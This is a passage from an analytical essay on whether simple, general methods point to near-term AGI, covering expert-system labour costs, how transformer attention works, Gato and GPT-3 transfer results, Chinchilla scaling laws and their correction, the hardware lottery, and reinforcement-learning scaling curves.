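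Cyc is strong evidence that writing knowledge by hand is a slow route to general intelligence, but it is only one project. It might have achieved more with a different notation or a larger staff.

### Counting the human work

Expert systems suggest testing the generality step by counting the hours of human work each new task needs. If a method takes E hours to develop and h hours for each task, n tasks take E + n·h hours. If h falls as n grows, something the tasks share contributes more to solving them, but if h stays the same, the shared engine is not solving them.

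Bennett and Engelmore recorded how long it took to build two EMYCIN systems. SACON's first 170 rules took about four hours each, or some 700 hours in all, while CLOT's 60 rules took about an hour each. The two systems weren't of the same standard, because CLOT was a prototype that relied on a third-year medical student's knowledge and no experienced physician had refined it. Better editing tools also made each rule quicker to enter. None of SACON's rules about metal and loads helped CLOT diagnose a bleeding disorder, so the builders had to gather the medical knowledge from scratch. A fair comparison has to hold the standard of performance fixed and separate the time saved by better editing tools from work that the method has taken over.

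Needing the same amount of work for each task doesn't make AGI impossible. At 700 hours each, 10,000 tasks would take seven million hours, or about 3,500 person-years, less than twice what Cyc took. But if half the rules changed every year, as XCON's did, and changing a rule took as long as writing one, upkeep would need 1,750 people working full time. The seven million hours also leave out every task that specialists can't express as rules.

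### Are specialists writing rules again?

Beren Millidge compares expert systems with the questions, worked answers and scoring guides that AI companies now buy from specialists, and the comparison is partly right. As with expert systems, companies approach one profession after another, and they will have to update some of the material as medicine, law and software change. If a model needs a new collection of examples for every profession and gains nothing from the earlier collections, it fails the test in the same way as EMYCIN.

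Expert systems and language models differ most in where they start. EMYCIN could do nothing in a new field until someone wrote rules for it. A language model can usually make a reasonable attempt at a task before any specialist is hired, because it has already learned from a vast amount of text. The specialists improve a skill the model partly has, so their hours measure only the work needed for that improvement.

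Specialists gave expert systems rules, but they give a model examples and scoring guides. An EMYCIN rule about platelets could never apply to an aircraft wing, whereas training on medical examples changes weights that the model also uses for law and engineering. A habit such as checking an answer against the evidence might therefore carry over from one field to another. A specialist who provides a scoring guide doesn't have to explain how to do the task, because the model can practise until it finds a method that scores well.

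To measure whether these advantages reduce the human work per task, a company could train a model on specialists' material from nine professions and see how much less material it needs for a tenth than a model without that training does. GPT-6 Astra passed a narrow version of this test on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. AI companies have published little about how many specialist hours each profession takes, or whether the number is falling.

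## Transformers

Nearly all the language models that specialists now help to train are transformers, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. People have since applied it to photographs, speech, proteins, robot arms and mathematical proofs, which makes it the best candidate so far for the "simple techniques" of premise 1.

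These successes support the generality step more strongly when more carries over from one field to the next. If engineers train a new network for each field, only the method carries over. A single trained model that works in many fields is better evidence, because the same weights have to work in all of them. The best evidence would be a trained model that also does tasks nobody trained it for.

### From tokens to predictions

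A program first splits the text into tokens, and the network looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table learned during training. In the smaller of the two original models, each vector has 512 numbers. The network adds to each vector a second one that encodes the token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same collection of words.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. The layer multiplies every vector by three learned tables to get a query, a key and a value. A query and a key produce a high score when they match, and the value is the information that a matching token passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens as the rows of Q, K and V, the formula is

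Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where d is the length of each key. QKᵀ holds the score of every query against every key, found by multiplying their entries in pairs and adding up the products. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Longer vectors tend to give larger scores, and dividing by √d corrects for this. Without it, softmax could put nearly all the weight on one token and leave gradient descent with almost no slope to follow.

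Suppose the text is "Maria lost her", each key has four numbers, and the query for "her" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Score | Score divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| her | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The result for "her" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (0, 0), or about (6.7, 2.4). Most of it comes from "Maria", the person the pronoun refers to. These numbers are invented, but a real network learns tables that produce useful matches. The original design runs eight such calculations side by side in each layer, each with its own tables, so one calculation can link pronouns to names while another links verbs to their objects.

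The layer adds the result to the token's vector. It then passes each vector separately through a small two-layer network, max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, and adds that result too. Adding to the vector instead of replacing it keeps the training signal from fading as it passes back through many layers. Older recurrent networks used gates for this purpose, as *Machine Learning* (2025) explains.

Each further layer repeats these steps with its own weights. The original transformer had six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. Most language models keep only the writing half, in which a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. After the last layer, the network turns each vector into a probability for every token that could come next. After "Maria lost her", it might give "keys" a probability of 0.2 and "way" 0.15.

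Training lowers the same penalty, −log p, that Karpathy's small program uses. Because no token can draw on later ones, a single pass through a 1,000-token passage gives about 1,000 predictions to score, and the network can compute them all at once, whereas an LSTM has to go through the passage in order. But doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons attention makes between queries and keys.

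A model trained only in this way continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers add post-training, which consists of fine-tuning on chosen examples and then reinforcement learning. In one common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its score minus the average score. If one answer in four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25. The network's layout stays the same throughout.

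Vaswani and colleagues' larger model set records for translation into German and French. For French, it used about a fifth of the compute of the best earlier single model. The researchers also got good results parsing English sentences. The attention formula contains nothing specific to language, so the design can work on anything that engineers can split into a sequence of tokens.

### The same design, trained again for each field

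DeepMind's 2015 Atari system is an example of the weakest kind of evidence that general intelligence is close. It was a convolutional network, not a transformer, and it estimated the future score for each joystick action from the last four screens. With the same architecture and settings for every game, it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored almost nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a larger set, but it also learned separate weights for each game, so neither system could use what it learned in one game to learn another faster.

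The Vision Transformer extended this evidence to images. It cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. A learned matrix converts each square's 768 colour values into a vector, and the rest is almost an ordinary transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared Vision Transformers with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. When both were first trained on about 300 million labelled images, Vision Transformers needed only a quarter to half as much compute to do equally well on average over five datasets. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, they did slightly worse than ResNets of similar size, probably because they had to learn regularities that convolution builds in.

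Engineers similarly adapted the design to speech by dividing recordings into short slices. The recogniser in *Transformer with Bidirectional Decoder for Speech Recognition* (2020) uses the attention formula above unchanged. OpenAI's Whisper, a transformer released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. On a standard set of audiobook recordings, it made about as many mistakes as an earlier system trained on that set, and it made about 55% fewer on other recordings.

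AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a less clear case. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next-best team's was 2.8. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, but its designers also added many components specifically for proteins. The network compared each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because parts that change together often touch. It also kept a table of the relations between every pair of amino acids and updated these relations in groups of three, since the distance from A to C can't exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. AlphaFold 2's success is good evidence that attention is useful in biology, but it gives little reason to think a plain transformer would have been enough.

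In 2025, Apple researchers built SimpleFold from ordinary transformer layers, without AlphaFold 2's triangle operations or evolutionary comparisons, and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. But most of SimpleFold's roughly nine million training examples were structures that AlphaFold 2 and other earlier systems had predicted, so it reached that accuracy partly by learning from more specialised models.

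### One trained model for many fields

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, DeepMind's 1.2-billion-parameter transformer, which learned 604 tasks with a single set of weights. Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Reed and colleagues turned all of Gato's data into tokens. They represented pieces of words as whole numbers below 32,000 and button presses as whole numbers below 1,024. They scaled each joint movement to between −1 and 1, divided that range into 1,024 steps and numbered the steps from 32,000 up. They split images into patches, as in the Vision Transformer. Gato then predicted the next token, whether it was part of a word or a motor command.

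Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist system that supplied the examples scores 100%. It matched or beat the average person at 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average person at 44, so training one model on everything lowered its performance on Atari. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and their tests of three model sizes suggested that a larger one would do better.

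Most of Gato's skill at control came from other programs. Reed and colleagues recorded specialist agents, many of which had learned a single environment by reinforcement learning, and trained Gato to imitate their better attempts. Each new game therefore required a system that could already play it. Gato combined existing skills in one network but did little to reduce the hours of work needed to add another task.

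Reed and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks helps Gato learn new ones. They kept four tasks out of the training data, then fine-tuned smaller versions of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. Training on all the other tasks helped with swinging up and balancing a pole, and with a robot assembly task. For collecting apples in a 3D maze, training on similar mazes was enough, and other environments added nothing. For Atari boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than any of the pretrained ones. The best result was on a robot arm, where Gato stacked blue blocks on green ones 60% of the time after 500 demonstrations, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations. This is substantial transfer, but the new task was very similar to one in Gato's original training data, which only included stacking red blocks on blue ones.

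*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concludes that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one model across tasks. A later agent gained more by starting from a model already trained on text and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes fine-tuning such a model on robot manipulation, navigation, video games and the control of computer screens. With imitation alone, the agent was poor at recovering from mistakes, so the team added reinforcement learning. In simulated homes not used in its training, the agent picked up the right object 83% of the time, outperforming a specialist that had access to the simulator's exact record of where everything was.

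### Tasks without a training set

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token. OpenAI tested it with few-shot prompts, which put some worked examples before a question. The weights don't change during the test, so the model must learn whatever it can from the examples in a single pass through the text.

With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 100% of two-digit additions, 80% of three-digit, 26% of four-digit and 9% of five-digit. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorised answers explain very little of the result. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-comprehension tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test. BERT-Large, an older transformer fine-tuned on these tests, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. When GPT-3 had to judge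 whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

These results are the clearest early evidence that one model could do many tasks without a training set for each. But web pages contain many sums, quizzes and translations, so GPT-3 was trained on many of the tasks without anyone intending it. The steep fall in accuracy between three-digit and five-digit addition also suggests that it had only partly learned to add. It is harder to test whether later models can do tasks they weren't trained on, because developers deliberately train them on a huge range of tasks. Hidden tests like the ARC-AGI-3 games are one way round this.

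Moving a language model to data that isn't language should be a cleaner test, since English text contains no photographs. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward weights. They trained only the parts that read the input and produce the output, plus a few scaling and position parameters, in total less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. The tasks were remembering strings of bits, computing exclusive-or, evaluating nested list operations, classifying digits and photographs, and sorting proteins by how they fold. The frozen model did about as well as transformers trained in full on each task. In sorting proteins into 1,195 categories, it scored 12.7%, compared with 9% for the fully trained transformer. Lu and colleagues suggested that learning language had produced computations useful for any kind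 of data.

In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021), Rothermel, Li and colleagues found a mistake in the comparison. Lu and colleagues had used the same learning rate (η, which scales each training step) for nearly every task. It suited the frozen networks but was too large for networks in which every weight could change. Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks, choosing the best rate for each network. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

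| Network | List operations | Digits | Photographs | Photographs, one pixel per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Language-trained, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random weights, all trainable | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Language-trained, all trainable | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

The frozen language model scores lower than full training on all four tasks, by more than 11 points on two of them. But a network pretrained on language outperforms a random one whenever both are frozen. When all the weights can change, pretraining on language gives a clear advantage on one task and a tiny one on another. So some of what a model learns from text carries over to pictures, but much less than the title of the first paper implies. *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024) points out that such transfer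 depends on the two kinds of data having something in common.

A recent experiment found much better transfer within a narrower area. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to carry out meaningless, randomly generated programs one small step at a time. It could then run programs people had written for a purpose, including binary multiplication and a logic puzzle solver, although it had seen nothing like them in training. The programming language can express any computation, so with enough steps and memory the model is in principle fully general. But an ordinary computer is just as general, and both need somebody to write the program, so Newell would have seen this as generality without much power.

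### The range in late 2026

Companies publish little about the design of their current models, but researchers generally believe they are based on the transformer. These models can do a far wider range of tasks than Gato, and they outperform most experts in several fields.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced results in three fields. Its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused, and with it the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. They also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving a standard logic problem takes exponentially longer as the problem grows. Finally, they proved that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks, exists as rigorous mathematics. Mathematicians had settled local smoothing in two dimensions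 in 2019. According to Yang (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"), the general proof depends on a newly constructed differential equation, and OpenAI had a computer-checked version a day after the model found it. The training data can't have contained this proof, but they probably contained a lot of practice at proving theorems.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), which accompanied a paper in *Science*, reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which it worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. Generalist doctors who could consult textbooks and the internet were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than doctors"; Park, 2026) relays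 an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. Comparing the system with them would probably narrow the gap.

MAI-DxO is also a system rather than a single trained model. It simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue about them and weigh the cost of each test. *Microsoft takes step toward 'medical superintelligence'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that an earlier version combined general-purpose models from several companies, including OpenAI and Google. MYCIN needed 450 handwritten rules for a few kinds of infection, whereas Microsoft's engineers could take most of the medical knowledge from general-purpose models and concentrate on organising the consultation.

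Single models can also do a wide range of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first among 74 models on an index of many benchmarks, with 65 points compared with a median of 40. A typical task on that index took it 44 minutes and cost $26.54.

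*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares Fable 5.2 with its main rivals. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a real open-source program is good enough to accept, Fable scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. This comparison somewhat favours Fable, because it ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon. On FrontierSWE v2, another programming benchmark, the three scored 69.9%, 65.5% and 61.2% respectively. Carbon beat Fable on business automation, 53.9% to 51.4%. Three companies that keep their methods secret scored within nine points of one another on each of these tests, which suggests that what they have in common matters more than any one company's refinements.

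### Replacing the transformer

The models that solve many tasks probably have attention in common. If attention were the reason they can do so, networks without it should do clearly worse with the same data and compute.

Much of the transformer's apparent lead over convolutional networks in image recognition came from comparing it with an old network trained with old techniques. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), by researchers at Facebook and Berkeley, modernised a standard ResNet step by step. Newer training techniques alone raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 78.8%. Design changes, several borrowed from vision transformers, then raised it to 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for a transformer of similar size.

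In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues made the comparison with far more compute. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The transformers they compared these with had trained on a slightly smaller version of the same dataset.

| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Training time, in thousands of chip-core hours |
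|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280 |

Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that can represent complicated relationships and trains stably. They acknowledged that transformers have a practical advantage when one system must handle several kinds of data, so matching transformers on photographs doesn't show that a convolutional network could have handled the range of data that Gato did.

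The results for language are more mixed. In 2024, a team led by NVIDIA trained several networks with eight billion parameters, including a transformer and Mamba-2, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba-2 keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of using attention to look back at every earlier token. It matched the transformer on many tests but did worse when it had to copy or recall details from its input. A hybrid that used attention in about 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

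Some older designs perform much worse than transformers. Lu and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs with random, frozen weights, so that any difference came from the design. The transformer solved exclusive-or perfectly, while the LSTM did no better than guessing. Adding some of the transformer's other features to the LSTM let it match the transformer at recognising digits, but it still scored only 17% on list operations, against the transformer's 34%. This is consistent with the gap Gundlach and colleagues measured between the two designs in ordinary training.

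These experiments suggest that data and compute account for most of the transformer's success in vision and a good part of it in language. Looking back precisely at earlier text does seem to matter, but a little attention is enough for that. The general method is therefore gradient descent on a large, flexible network with a great deal of data, and the transformer is one of several designs that work. This makes the generality step less dependent on one lucky invention. The transformer's many successes are also partly due to the datasets, which people had to find or build for each field.

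### The hardware lottery

The transformer may also owe its position to the chips available when it appeared. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses the term in its title for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker wanted to explain why good ideas in computing sometimes take decades to be adopted.

Her main example is neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications. Ordinary processors handle these slowly because data has to pass through a narrow channel to and from memory. Graphics processors, made for video games, happened to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics processors. Software also played a part, since LISP and Prolog, the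 favourite languages of AI researchers until the mid-1990s, made expert systems easy to write and neural networks awkward.

Attention fits graphics processors unusually well. Vaswani and colleagues used the dot product to score queries against keys because it could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code. This made it much faster in practice than an alternative that takes a similar number of operations in theory. Attention also lets the processor work on every token at once. An equally good method that had to process text in order would have looked worse in 2017.

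Hooker expected specialised chips to make this problem worse. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so manufacturers designed for methods that already had customers. Capsule networks, which were meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the accelerators most researchers used. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers and warns that hardware built for them could hold back text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it token by token.

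The hardware lottery can explain why transformers beat their rivals, but not why they work on photographs, proteins and proofs, so it does little to weaken the generality step. But it makes the spread of transformers weaker evidence than it looks. A biologist who picks a transformer because the chips and software are ready hasn't tested whether something else would do better. The implications for the nearness step are less clear. There could be a better method that lacks suitable hardware, which would make progress faster than the record of transformers implies, but Hooker acknowledged how hard it is to know what an idea would have achieved on different machines.

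The finding that convolutional networks perform as well as transformers depends on the hardware. Smith and colleagues optimised their convolutional networks for TPU-v4, one generation of Google's chips, and noted that the networks perform less well on other devices.

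## Scaling laws and the bitter lesson

If data and compute account for most of the transformer's success, more of both might be enough to reach AGI. Evidence on this question comes from scaling laws and the bitter lesson. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls in experiments as its size and training data grow. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from history that general methods which exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge, a thesis he calls the bitter lesson.

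### What a hundred times the compute buys

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and L the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens a model has to predict. The constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

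E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since even a perfect model couldn't always predict whether a stranger's next word will be "big" or "large". The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss from the finite amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to a model with ten times as many parameters and training tokens.

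| | Chinchilla | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, about 6 × N × D operations | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Penalty for text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A loss of 1.94 is equivalent to guessing at random among about 6.9 tokens, a loss of 1.81 to guessing among 6.1, and the lowest achievable loss to guessing among 5.4. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore removes half of the reducible loss. Each further hundredfold increase removes half of what is left.

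Small differences in loss can matter, so these returns may be better than they look. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and less than 0.06 lower for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

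The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the penalty for limited text by about 13%. They had also averaged their errors instead of adding them up, so their fitting program stopped too early. With the corrected constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366), the two predictions become 1.97 and 1.89. The original formula had put the larger model at 1.81, slightly below the corrected floor of 1.82.

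The practical advice still holds with the corrected constants. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because a 1% increase in parameters then helps as much as a 1% increase in tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives from this that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are nearly equal, the ratio hardly changes. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

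Estimating how much improvement is left requires more care, because the estimate depends on the floor. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same formula to another collection of web text, and its constants give a floor of about 1.87. The floor depends on the text as much as on the method. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits the original experiments well but predicts the loss of larger models less accurately the further it extrapolates.

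### The same curve for pictures, video and mathematics

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, looked for scaling laws outside language. They trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and computer-generated mathematics problems, changing little except settings such as width, depth and learning rate. In each case the loss followed

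L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^a,

where L∞ is the floor for that kind of data and C₀ and a are constants. Halving the part above the floor takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute.

| Data | a | Increase in compute that halves the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Mathematics problems | 0.17 | 59 times |
| Video | 0.14 | 141 times |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |

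This is some of the best evidence for the generality step. These models improved in every field with more of the same resource, whereas expert systems needed new human knowledge for each one. The claim is also precise enough to test, since researchers can fit the curve to small models and check whether a large one falls on it.

The evidence has limits. Henighan and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of data, so only the method was general. The compute needed for a given improvement also varied greatly, and a developer may not be able to afford enough to improve a model further, even if the scaling curve is smooth. Some of the agreement between kinds of data may reflect how researchers ran the experiments. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as roughly C^0.7 for every kind of data, in line with earlier work on language. Hoffmann and colleagues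 later put the exponent for language at about 0.5. They attributed part of the difference to the fact that the earlier work had used the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length.

The mathematics experiment is relevant to the inference that AGI is near, since AGI would have to handle problems unlike its training examples. Henighan and colleagues tested their models on problems harder than any in the training data. Larger models did better, but only because they had a lower loss on the training problems. Small and large models with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

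### The scaling hypothesis

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and much the same design, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had built it to do so. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen took this as support for the old and unpopular idea that intelligence is only simple neural units and learning rules "applied to diverse experiences" at a scale nobody had yet reached.

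This is the strongest version of the argument from simple methods, because it joins the generality step to the nearness step. On this view, the method already exists and only has to be enlarged. Branwen also proposed a mechanism, in which a large network contains a vast number of possible sub-models and training favours whichever ones predict the data most simply. Early in training, shortcuts do best, because a network can memorise common sums such as 2 + 2 more easily than it can learn to add. But there are about eight billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and a sub-model that memorised all their sums would be enormous. With enough examples, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums is one that adds.

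If this is right, a larger model trained on more varied data will keep replacing memorised answers with general procedures. GPT-3, which was much better at adding three-digit numbers than five-digit ones, had partly done this. The mechanism is still a conjecture, and Branwen called the question of why large networks generalise so well "heavily debated".

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen reviewed the hypothesis and made predictions for the next two years, and he later added notes on how they turned out. He suggested that automated theorem-proving might be close to a sudden improvement, and AI systems have since proved major open conjectures. He expected that video generation would mostly need engineering and scale. He wrongly predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models.

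He predicted that scale alone would make networks resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool them. He later noted that nobody had confirmed this and that researchers had dropped the question. He also predicted that scale alone would bring continual learning, which he thought would "just happen" if developers kept training a model as it worked. He still considers this prediction well supported but notes that nobody uses continual learning in practice. So the hypothesis has predicted the general direction of progress well, but has done less well at predicting when, or whether, a particular ability will appear.

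### From loss to ability

A model can reach a low loss without gaining the abilities people want from it. Henighan and colleagues' billion-parameter models came close to the lowest achievable loss on images of 8 × 8 pixels, so they were nearly perfect at predicting thumbnails, but that is far from nearly perfect vision. Similarly, web text contains far more gossip and advertising than research mathematics, so a model can lower its average loss a good deal without getting better at proofs.

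Loss and ability are sometimes more closely related. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image models to label photographs, labelling errors kept falling smoothly with model size even after the original loss had almost stopped falling. The last small improvements in loss evidently reflected a lot of information about what was in the pictures.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check how often loss predicts task scores. In the simplest case, a score y depends on the loss x through a formula such as y = a·e^(cx) + b, which researchers can fit to small models and extend to large ones. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) followed such a curve closely. On others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, or showed no trend.

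Results also depended on the details of the test. On a test of common-sense questions, one research group's models showed no steady improvement, while another group's followed a clean curve. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Which of two training datasets looked better could also depend on whether researchers measured the loss on computer code or web pages.

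The 39% figure makes these results look more damaging than they are. Some of the models had as few as 20 million parameters, and small models often score near chance, where no trend can show. In one case, a trend appeared once Lourie and colleagues looked at models with a wider range of losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites evidence that loss does track ability as long as the training data stay the same, even when researchers change a model's size or architecture. But developers change their data constantly, partly because better data are a cheap way to improve a model.

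A scaling law therefore gives forecasters a good guide to the loss a developer can reach with a given budget, but a much weaker guide to which jobs the resulting model can do, because the formula doesn't specify the loss L at which a system could, for example, run a laboratory.

### Running short of text

Chinchilla's rule makes training text as important as chips. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 292 trillion. Engineers can filter web pages better and reuse the good ones a few times, but buying more chips doesn't increase the amount of text people write.

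In *Will scaling work?*, written about eight months after the release of GPT-4, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the question as a debate between two invented characters. The sceptic starts from an estimate that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ operations of training, about a billion times as many as the largest models of the time. Training it would take roughly 100,000 times more text than seemed to be available, so a few twofold improvements in data efficiency would hardly help.

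The believer replies that models can produce their own training material. Once a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, its developers can reward the successful attempt to raise the success rate, then move on to harder problems. The sceptic objects that nobody had shown this to work at scale, and that a new piece of reasoning, unlike a game of Go, has no clear winning condition.

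The evidence so far favours the believer. To show how weak language models were, the sceptic pointed out that GPT-4 could fix only 1.7% of the software problems on a benchmark called SWE-bench, and that models weren't competitive on ARC. Both weaknesses had largely gone by 2026. Much of the improvement came from the kind of practice the believer described, which has eased the shortage mainly for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

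Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would bring AGI by 2040. He thought a model that reached the floor could automate most intellectual work, but was unsure whether anyone could get near it. Others have concluded that bigger training runs are no longer enough. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to begin in 2026.

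### Reinforcement learning has its own curves

Learning from practice means reinforcement learning, and its results don't follow the Chinchilla formula. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the question. They trained language models on mathematics problems and measured the share of new problems of the same kind that the models solved. It followed an S-shaped curve,

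R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^k),

where R₀ is the starting score, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and k the steepness.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and k is 1. It reaches 40% when C equals C_mid. Ten times as much compute brings it to 56.4%, and another tenfold increase brings it to 59.6%. The second increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the first and adds about three points.

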